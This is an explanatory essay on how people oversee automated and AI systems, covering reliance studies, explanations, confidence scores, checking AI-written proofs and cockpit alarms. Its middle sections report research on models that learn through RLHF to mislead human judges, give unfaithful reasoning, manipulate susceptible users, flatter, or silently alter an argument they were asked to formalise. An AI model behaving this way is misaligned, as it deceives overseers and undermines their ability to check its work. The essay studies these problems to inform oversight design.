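| Wait | The suggestion after a delay of 30 seconds |

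Buçinca and colleagues call the last three cognitive forcing, a medical term for procedures that interrupt a quick judgement and make the doctor think again. Taken together, these three led people to accept wrong suggestions significantly less often than the two conditions that showed the suggestion immediately. But people still over-relied on the suggestions, accepting some wrong ones on questions they would probably have answered better alone.

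People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing may do least for those most inclined to accept whatever the machine suggests. The task was also short, with nothing at stake. A clerk who has to get past the same obstacle 200 times a day may soon learn to do it without thinking, like the students who opened the right readings but didn't take them in.

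In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw its findings straight away, and others had to enter their own provisional findings first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So judging first made the radiologists more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. The extra step didn't make the work take longer, which surprised the researchers.

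By the break-even arithmetic given earlier, a general shift towards the radiologist's own view helps only if the machine is wrong often enough in ways she can see. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians diagnose written cases, and compared showing them a chatbot's opinion before and after they gave their own. Physicians scored about 85% when they saw its opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% without it. The order may matter much less than having the advice when the advice is mostly good, but this result is little evidence of what happens when the advice is bad.

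Making a judgement first also doesn't protect people from later changing it for the worse. The pathologists in Rosbach's study had made independent estimates two weeks earlier, and still moved almost halfway towards the AI's. However, they didn't have their earlier estimates in front of them, whereas a radiologist who has just typed "no bleed" would have to contradict herself on the same screen.

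The strongest practical reason to record a first judgement is that an organisation can then count, once it knows the correct answers, how often its overseers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Without that record it can't tell whether they improve on the machine or merely agree with it. How much extra work this takes depends on what the software is for. If the radiologist was going to read the whole scan anyway, writing down her conclusion takes seconds. If the hospital bought the software so that she could skip most of the reading, judging first means she has to do that reading after all. The hospital could then ask for a first judgement on only a random sample of scans, though a radiologist who knows which scans are in the sample may take more care with them.

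### Asking for advice, and waiting for it

Showing advice only on request interrupts people least, because those who are sure of their answer can carry on. But they may be wrong. Green and Chen found that more confident workers predicted less accurately, and a system that advises only those who ask would have given these workers no advice. Advice on request therefore suits consultation better than oversight. A radiologist might ask for a second view on a doubtful shadow, but she won't ask about a bleed she hasn't noticed. The hospital could let her choose when to see the software's reading and still have the software alert her if she is about to sign a report that contradicts that reading.

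A delay gives people time to form their own view, but some will wait for the answer instead of studying the scan. Delay also wastes the most time of the three forcing designs if people have nothing else to do while they wait. At 30 seconds a case, a radiologist with 100 scans would spend 50 minutes of her day waiting. A program that already takes half a minute to produce its result needs no added delay, as long as the scan is on the screen while it runs.

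By contrast, the pathologists working against a ten-second countdown gave more weight to the AI. A hospital that cuts reading times after installing software may produce the same effect in its radiologists, and it would then be hard to tell whether they had come to trust the software or had run out of time to disagree with it.

Jovchevski and colleagues favour deliberate friction of another kind. One tool they discuss is the reflection machine, which prompts people to reconsider a decision, for example by asking a question about it. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" label suggests that such a prompt has to ask something people can answer only by looking at the evidence. Someone reading a scan could be asked which slice shows the bleed, for instance, because they could answer "Are you sure?" with a click and without looking.

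### The machine as second reader

A person and a machine can also work separately, with someone comparing their conclusions afterwards, which keeps the first human judgement free of the advice. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, described earlier, worked this way, with a joint discussion of flagged cases. Each of the 55,581 women had three independent readings, so Dembrower and colleagues (2023) could compare different pairs of readers. One radiologist plus the AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, and two radiologists led to 250. This confirmed what the researchers had set out to show, that replacing one of the radiologists with the AI would not make detection worse.

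This arrangement is attractive for a clinic where two people already read every image, because it saves one of the readings. Where only one person reads, it saves nothing and adds the work of settling disagreements. In both cases, the problem of deference moves to the discussion, when people know what the machine concluded. A clinic might hide which finding came from the software until the discussion is over, given how much an AI label alone changed behaviour in Klingbeil's game. Nobody appears to have tested this in screening.

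### Evidence without a verdict

The machine can also help people find information and leave the conclusion to them. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), whose work Manzey and colleagues summarise, gave pilots in a simulator an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version reported where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either version than with no aid when it was right, but worse when it was wrong, and the drop was larger with the version that gave recommendations. Pilots followed its recommendations even when they could feel from the aircraft's handling that the advice was wrong.

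Gajos and Mamykina (2022) removed the recommendation in the same kind of meal task that Buçinca used. People who saw only the AI's explanation, which gave the relevant nutrition facts, had to work out the answer themselves. They made better decisions than people without help and learned something about nutrition. People who received a recommendation along with the explanation also made better decisions, but they learned nothing, even when they had made their own choice first.

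The drawback is that people must do the reasoning every time, which takes longer and leaves in place some errors that a good recommendation would have prevented. This approach also works only if the machine withholds its conclusion. In Manzey's first experiment, students whose aid gave only a diagnosis followed a wrong one about as often as students whose aid also planned and carried out the repair. A diagnosis is already a conclusion, and so, to a lesser degree, is a mark on a scan, because it shows the radiologist where to look, and an unmarked region suggests that there is nothing to find. If the hospital wants her to catch bleeds that the software has missed, it should let her read the unmarked scan before the marks appear.

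## Showing reasons, confidence and evidence so that output can be checked

Many systems support their conclusions with reasons, a confidence percentage or a list of sources. Gaube and colleagues write that explanations and stated uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. But a radiologist needs grounds for accepting or rejecting a particular finding. A chatbot can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and those reasons may make her more willing to accept the answer but not help her check it.

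Total accuracy can improve even when explanations lead people to catch fewer of a machine's errors. Suppose a machine gets 800 of 1,000 outputs right. An overseer accepts 680 of the right outputs, wrongly changes the other 120, and corrects 100 of the 200 wrong ones, which leaves 220 errors. After the designer adds explanations, she accepts 760 right outputs and 120 wrong ones. Only 160 errors remain, but she now catches 80 of the machine's errors instead of 100. To test whether explanations help people check, researchers therefore have to count right and wrong outputs separately.

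### Two experiments with different results

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people who work with an AI about as accurate as they are. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had counted most towards the answer. People and AI together could do better than either alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

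*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze and a simulated AI suggested an exit. When the AI explained its suggestion by showing its route, people accepted fewer wrong exits in hard mazes, but not in easy ones. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

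The two results are compatible. A person can follow a line through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. Highlighting "delicious" in a beer review doesn't save the worker any reading, because they still have to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer was sarcastic.

### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept advice only to the extent that it reduces the time and effort needed to verify that advice. Fok and Weld think most explanations fail because most tasks offer no quick and easy way to verify an answer, however the machine presents its reasons.

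A little arithmetic shows why a bad explanation can be worse than none. If an output is wrong with probability *q*, accepting a wrong one costs *L*, and a check that always reveals an error costs *v*, then checking is worthwhile when

*v* < *qL*.

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong and each accepted error adds 100 minutes of later work. Any check that takes less than five minutes is worth making, so an explanation that cuts a check from ten minutes to two makes it worthwhile. But if fluent reasons convince the overseer that only 1% of outputs are wrong when the rate is still 5%, she will skip every check that takes more than a minute.

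Later work mostly supports Fok and Weld. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check.

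Romeo and Conti concluded from their review that both technical and oversimplified explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to trust automation too much when its output was harder to check.

People may also fail to notice that they can't judge an answer. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proposes giving a chatbot a profile of the user's expertise so that it adds warnings where the user is weak. The chatbot added warnings on 1 of 30 computing questions when given a language-technology specialist's profile, and on all 30 when given a literature professor's. Yang and Ma tested only when the warnings appeared, not what people did with them. A warning doesn't make an answer easier to check,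 though it may persuade someone to ask a colleague who can check it.

Fok and Weld's claim that explanations are useful only insofar as they help someone verify an output holds for a person deciding on one output, but explanations have other uses. A claimant who loses a benefit needs reasons in order to appeal. Engineers can also learn from explanations that a program gets its answers in a way that will fail elsewhere. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that software trained to detect pneumonia could also recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, and heat maps highlighted the metal markers that staff place in the image.

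For that purpose, the explanation has to be faithful, which means it describes what produced the output. A chatbot's written reasons often aren't faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Faithfulness matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a lending program used an applicant's race, but it matters much less for the maze, because a route that crosses no walls is right however the machine found it.

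### What a confidence score can add

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right. Software that reports 90% confidence on a set of scans should be right on nine in ten of them. As with the risk scores for defendants, calibration can be checked only across a group of cases, and good calibration overall can hide large differences within the group. Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 scans, reporting 90% confidence every time. It is right on 855 of the 900 scans of adults and 45 of the 100 scans of children. The score is calibrated overall, because 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, but the software's 45% accuracy on children is worse than random guessing.

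A calibrated score can be useless even without such a hidden group. If software is right 90% of the time and reports 90% on every scan, the radiologist can't tell from the score which scans need more care. It has to vary, as in this invented example of software that says whether each of 1,000 scans shows a bleed:

| Software's confidence | Scans | Software's errors | Errors of a radiologist who is right 75% of the time | Errors of a radiologist who is right 55% of the time |
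|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 40 | 200 | 360 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 50 | 90 |

The first radiologist should accept the software's answer on the 800 scans and use her own on the other 200. That reduces total errors from 120 to 90. If the second did the same, the total would rise to 130, so he does best by accepting every answer.

The confidence score for a yes-or-no answer is never below 50%, because the software would then give the other answer. So a low score alone is no reason to reverse an answer. The overseer also needs evidence the software did not use, such as the patient's history, or an ability to see things in the image that the software misses. If she has neither, she can still order another test when the score is low.

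In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they saw the AI's confidence, they relied on it more where its confidence was higher, as a designer would hope, but their predictions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need enough knowledge of their own to make up for the AI's errors. These participants had little, and the cases that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for them too.

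The table also contains 40 errors that the software made with 95% confidence, a third of all its errors. A hospital that asks people to check only the low-confidence scans will miss all 40.

### When a chatbot writes that it isn't sure

Chatbots can express uncertainty in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, with wording such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Their accuracy seemed to improve because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

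Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in chatbot answers with the answers' accuracy. People overestimated the accuracy when they read the chatbot's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the probability that the model assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

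Hedged wording can help people check output if the hedges appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Developers who choose models by their test scores therefore favour those that guess.

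### Output trained to win approval

Developers also train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. This improves the answers if the raters can tell which ones are right, but otherwise it rewards answers that merely look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. The training made the models no better at either task, but it made people more likely to approve their output. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. After training, the question-answering model backed wrong answers with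 invented or selective evidence, and the programming model wrote programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try but failed more thorough ones.

These were small models, and the people judging them were in a hurry, but overseers are often in a hurry too. Nobody had to intend deception for this to happen. A designer who improves an assistant by tracking how often overseers accept its output is collecting the same kind of signal, and may lower the overseers' detection rate without noticing.

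In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made the chatbot excessively agreeable. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. In experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on feedback could learn to manipulate the 2% of users who were susceptible and behave normally with everyone else. Such manipulation would barely change an average taken over all users.

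Developers can instead train models for legibility, meaning that a person can follow and check their solutions. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) observed that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding it in one for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the other for wrong solutions that it accepted. They repeatedly retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution.

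As training went on, people working under a time limit got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. So the method made honest solutions easier to check, but it also produced a model that was better at fooling people. That model also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. A program could easily mark every answer in the study right or wrong, which isn't possible for a legal opinion or a diagnosis.

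The reasoning of later models has not become legible on its own. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Most of them, though not the Claude models, produced some reasoning that people couldn't follow but then gave a readable final answer, so someone who reads only the answer can't tell that the reasoning was illegible.

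### Checking a summary against its sources

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what research shows about reversing a certain blood thinner, and gets a summary of 12 statements, each with a source. To check a statement, she has to open the source, find the relevant passage, and decide whether it supports the statement and whether the source is any good. At three minutes each, checking all 12 takes 36 minutes. If reading up on the question herself would have taken an hour, the checked summary saves her 24 minutes. Skipping the checks would save her nearly the whole hour, so she will be tempted to trust the summary.

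She could check a sample. If three of the 12 statements lack support and she opens three sources at random, she has a 62% chance of finding at least one unsupported statement. Three in 12 is realistic, since *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu et al., 2025) found that about 30% of the individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it gave. Newer models may do better, but she would have to measure that for her own kind of question.

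Most people don't open the sources. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Many of those searches were surely trivial. Still, sources can reassure people who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

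A designer can make checking faster by quoting the supporting passage beside each statement, with a link to where it appears in the source. Software can confirm that the quotation appears there, so the doctor only has to decide whether it supports the statement in context. That might take 20 seconds per statement instead of three minutes, or four minutes for the whole summary.

Even then, she can't tell what the summary left out. If the chatbot ignored the one large trial that found serious side effects, all 12 statements may be accurate and the summary may still be dangerous. She would have to search for that trial herself, so checking a summary that someone will base a treatment on needs to include at least one search that doesn't start from the summary's own sources.

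### Checking a proof that a computer has already checked

A computer does nearly all the work of verifying a machine-checked mathematical proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Users can know that the theorem holds without following the argument, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended.

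A single wrong symbol can change what a formal statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon be noticed. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it after the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, even if the statement does not express that conjecture.

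On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. Estimates of the share range from about a third, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, to about 45% of the papers, according to Buzzard.

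A mathematician checking one of these manuscripts first has to find out whether it comes with Lean code. If it doesn't, she has to check it like any other paper, but with less reason to trust it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Buzzard notes that none of them had Lean code. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also corrected 14 others and said an internal audit had found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) instead says that outside experts found the sign error.

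If there is code, she compares its main statement with the main theorem in the paper. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is a narrower corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code verified the full result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily assume it did.

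How long this comparison takes depends on the statement and hardly at all on the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read that much code, but Lean's standard library, Mathlib, already contains a carefully checked statement of the hypothesis, so a reader only has to confirm that the code proves that statement. By contrast, stating the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the geometry of shapes defined by equations, took more than 10,000 lines of Lean because Mathlib lacked the definitions. Any of those lines could contain a mistake that changes the statement's meaning.

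Next she has to run the code, which can take a lot of computing power. Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. She should also check that the code contains no extra assumptions and no uses of "sorry", the Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof. The kernel can have faults too, and developers found one in 2026. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and these are unlikely to share a fault, so she can run the proof through more than one.

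If all this succeeds, she knows that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's argument for it is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with an example from school algebra. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a proof of this with the wrong factors, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to put that argument into Lean. The chatbot used the right factors without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof. Someone who took this as verification of the original argument would have approved a mistake.

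They found a similar mismatch in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that OpenAI released in September. The paper's bound requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five, which makes it weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem stands, but mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper have to check it themselves.

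Independent checking of the 722 manuscripts has been slow. In October Buzzard looked at 30 of them in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and one had been formally verified. On 12 November he wrote that many of the papers had not yet gone through all the tests he recommends, though he had no reason to think they would fail. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

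Poor writing is part of the reason. A mathematician quoted in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The release also included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported that this proof was still unchecked. It also reported that the number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose work the proof makes easier, did not know whether anyone understood it.

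The public claim about a theorem can also differ from the written theorem. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of physicists assessed the 1,147-page manuscript. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a highly critical blog post, describes the assessments of the main result as mostly checking that the Lean code agreed with the text. According to the post, OpenAI presented another part of the manuscript as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, although the construction lacks the Higgs field that model requires. If this criticism is right, neither Lean nor comparing the code with the text would have revealed the problem.

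## Designing displays and alarms for systems that run continuously

Pilots and plant operators have to judge a process as it changes, unlike a mathematician, who can take a month to check a proof. Whether they understand the process in time depends largely on what they see and hear.

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The engines worked normally to the end, but the crew had lost reliable speed readings for about a minute.

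### What the crew of Air France 447 could see

France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The plane was cruising at 35,000 feet, with the captain resting outside the cockpit, when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Because the speed readings disagreed, the computers switched off the autopilot and automatic throttle. They also changed the flight controls to a mode without the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

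The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. Within 11 seconds his colleague said "we've lost the speeds", but neither man began the procedure for unreliable airspeed. A stall warning sounded briefly at the start, then continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off.

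The computers had detected the cause of the trouble, but the message screen listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. Several other cues pointed the wrong way:

| Cue | What it could suggest | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| A message gave a maximum speed but no minimum | The danger was flying too fast | The plane was slowing down |
| Green guidance bars vanished, then came back | The guidance was valid again | The bars were calling for a climb |
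| The plane shook | It was flying too fast | It was close to stalling |
| The stall warning stopped | The stall was over | The computers had rejected the data behind the warning |

The last cue was especially misleading. To prevent false warnings, the designers had programmed the computers to ignore the angle of the airflow when measured speeds were below 60 knots. In the deep stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up. Silence could mean either that there was no stall or that the computers had no valid readings, so a warning system needs a separate signal for invalid readings.

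The cockpit was also noisy. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. One of the pilots pressed a lit button that didn't silence the alert, instead of the unlit button next to it that would have.

Better displays might not have saved the plane. The copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, and the captain had left without clearly naming his deputy. The BEA also found that other crews who lost their airspeed in cruise had never applied the emergency manoeuvre, and that airlines, manufacturers and regulators had failed to learn from this. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash*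 (2026), the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that the case concerned Air France's training and Airbus's warnings to airlines, and that both companies said they would appeal.

### When automation hides a fault

The autopilot on flight 447 disconnected suddenly, but automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge called this camouflage. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at five metres by adjusting an inlet valve that is normally 40% open. A leak starts and grows, so the valve has to open by another 10 percentage points every hour. The level stays at five metres for six hours, until the valve is fully open. The level then starts to fall, so the operator gets a low-level alarm only after the valve can open no further.

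In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept the wings nearly level until it was close to the limit of its control. When the captain switched it off, the plane rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he recovered. On Air France flight 447, the stabiliser on the tail automatically moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. In many aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder as the plane slows, and so feels a stall coming. The A330 needed no extra pull in the control mode it was in, and the BEA thought this might have helped to hide the approaching stall from the copilot.

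Bainbridge recommended that the automation monitor for unusual movements, such as a valve that keeps opening. She also wanted displays to show target values next to actual ones. In the tank, the useful target is the valve's normal position, because the water level will look perfect for six hours. Showing targets is harder for a process whose correct temperature changes from minute to minute. The computer can display the current limits, but Bainbridge pointed out that a computer that has those limits can also do the monitoring. She added that operators won't watch a screen on which failures almost never appear.

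Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automatic systems should fail obviously. People's performance often declines gradually, which can be an advantage, but a machine's gradual decline is hard to notice. An obvious failure isn't enough, though. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot was off, but they also needed to know why.

She endorsed wiring the displays for the most important readings directly to the instruments and using software displays for the details, so that a computer failure would not blank the most important readings. Direct wiring does not help if the instrument is wrong. The A330 had a separate standby display, but the speed it showed was wrong for 54 seconds because it too depended on a tube that had iced over.

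### Knowing what the machine is set to do

A mode error happens when an operator is wrong about what the system is set to do, and so misreads it or gives it the wrong command. The officers of the Royal Majesty made one when they thought the GPS display was still showing satellite positions after it had switched to dead reckoning.

In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Pilots used the same knob and small window to set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. The window showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for 3,300 feet a minute, which was about four times as steep. Investigators could not be certain what the crew had done, but one leading explanation was that they had dialled in an angle while the system was set to vertical speed. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with all four digits.

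An automated system can change mode without anyone touching it. Before the autopilot disconnected on Air France flight 447, the green guidance bars showed the pilots how to hold the cruising altitude. The bars later disappeared, and when they came back they were set to hold a vertical speed, at one point a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. They looked the same, and the change appeared only as small text that the pilots never read out. The BEA, which investigated the crash, thought it likely, though not certain, that the copilot followed the bars. It recommended a review of whether pilots should have to re-engage them by hand, which would give the crew a reason to check the mode.

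### Showing the physics

Designers can write messages only for the faults they foresee. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed an alternative, ecological interface design, in papers around 1990. The designer works out the system's purpose, the physical laws that constrain it, and the equipment that does the work, then shows all of these together. An unforeseen fault may still violate a physical constraint, and the operator can see the violation on the display.

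For example, a display for a water tank can show the inflow as a bar at the top of the tank and the outflow as a bar at the bottom, with a line joining the ends of the bars. The slope of the line shows whether the level should be rising or falling. If 10 litres a minute flow in and 8 flow out, the tank should gain 2 litres a minute. If it is losing 1 litre a minute instead, 3 litres a minute are going somewhere else. The operator can see this even if nobody thought to install a leak alarm.

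Vicente and his colleagues tested a display that adds graphics of the flows of water and heat to a conventional view of the equipment and its settings. They used DURESS, a simulated plant in which two reservoirs supply heated water. In the longest study, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had six people run the plant almost daily for about six months, three with the added graphics and three with only the conventional display. The two groups were about equally fast on average in routine work, though the group with the conventional display was less consistent. The group with the graphics was generally better at detecting and diagnosing faults, but some of its members could operate the plant from the graphics without gaining a deep understanding of it.

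Six people are too few to show how large the benefit is. DURESS is far simpler than a refinery, and engineers can write down its physics completely, which they can't do for a patient or a benefit claim. The graphics also depend on the sensors, since a faulty flow meter can look just like a leak. Reising and Sanderson (2004) found that having too few sensors could make faults harder to diagnose with an ecological display.

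The BEA suggested something similar for aircraft, a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air and of the balance between speed and height. A plane that climbs with only enough engine power for level flight loses speed as it gains height. At an airspeed of about 460 knots, climbing 3,000 feet slows it by roughly 80 knots, before counting the extra drag. If such a display had used the plane's height and its motion sensors, it could have shown that flight 447 was losing speed as it climbed, while the airspeed readings were wrong.

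### Showing what the automation is doing

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what the automation is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments on such displays and found promising improvements in situation awareness and performance, without a general rise in workload. The tasks and the information displayed varied widely between experiments, so these results don't mean that every extra panel helps.

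In the air traffic experiment described earlier, a display of aircraft altitudes greatly reduced the harm from the software's first bad recommendation. Wickens attributes this to better situation awareness. But the display improved awareness more when the advice was perfectly reliable, and improved performance more when the advice failed. The controllers may instead have checked the advice against the altitudes when they needed to, without having been more aware of the situation beforehand. Under either explanation, a panel that showed only the software's reasoning would have contained the same error.

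### Why most alarms can be false

People can't watch every display continuously, so they depend on alarms. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of normal checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 normal checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *h* the share of faults caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

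*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Even a detector this good would sound about 14 false alarms a day if it checked once a minute. Hospitals have a similar problem. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the monitors in five intensive care units for a month and found an average of 187 audible alarms per bed per day. About 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they reviewed were false.

A designer can raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but it will then miss more faults. If the readings follow bell curves for both normal and faulty conditions, moving the threshold of the same detector gives these results for 100,000 checks:

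| False alarm rate | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% |

Better evidence improves an alarm more than changing its threshold does. Suppose two detectors each catch 99% of faults and give a false alarm on 1% of fault-free checks. If the alarm sounds only when both agree, it catches 98 of 100 faults and gives about 10 false alarms in 100,000 fault-free checks. This works only if the detectors' errors are independent. The errors of the A330's three speed systems were not, because all three iced up in the same cloud.

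People learn how often an alarm is right. In experiments in the 1990s, Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Someone who did this with the alarm that is right 9% of the time would respond to only about nine of the 99 faults it caught. But if a check takes two minutes, checking every alarm is still worthwhile as long as ignoring a fault loses more than about 22 minutes. A quick way to check alarms may therefore help more than a slightly better alarm.

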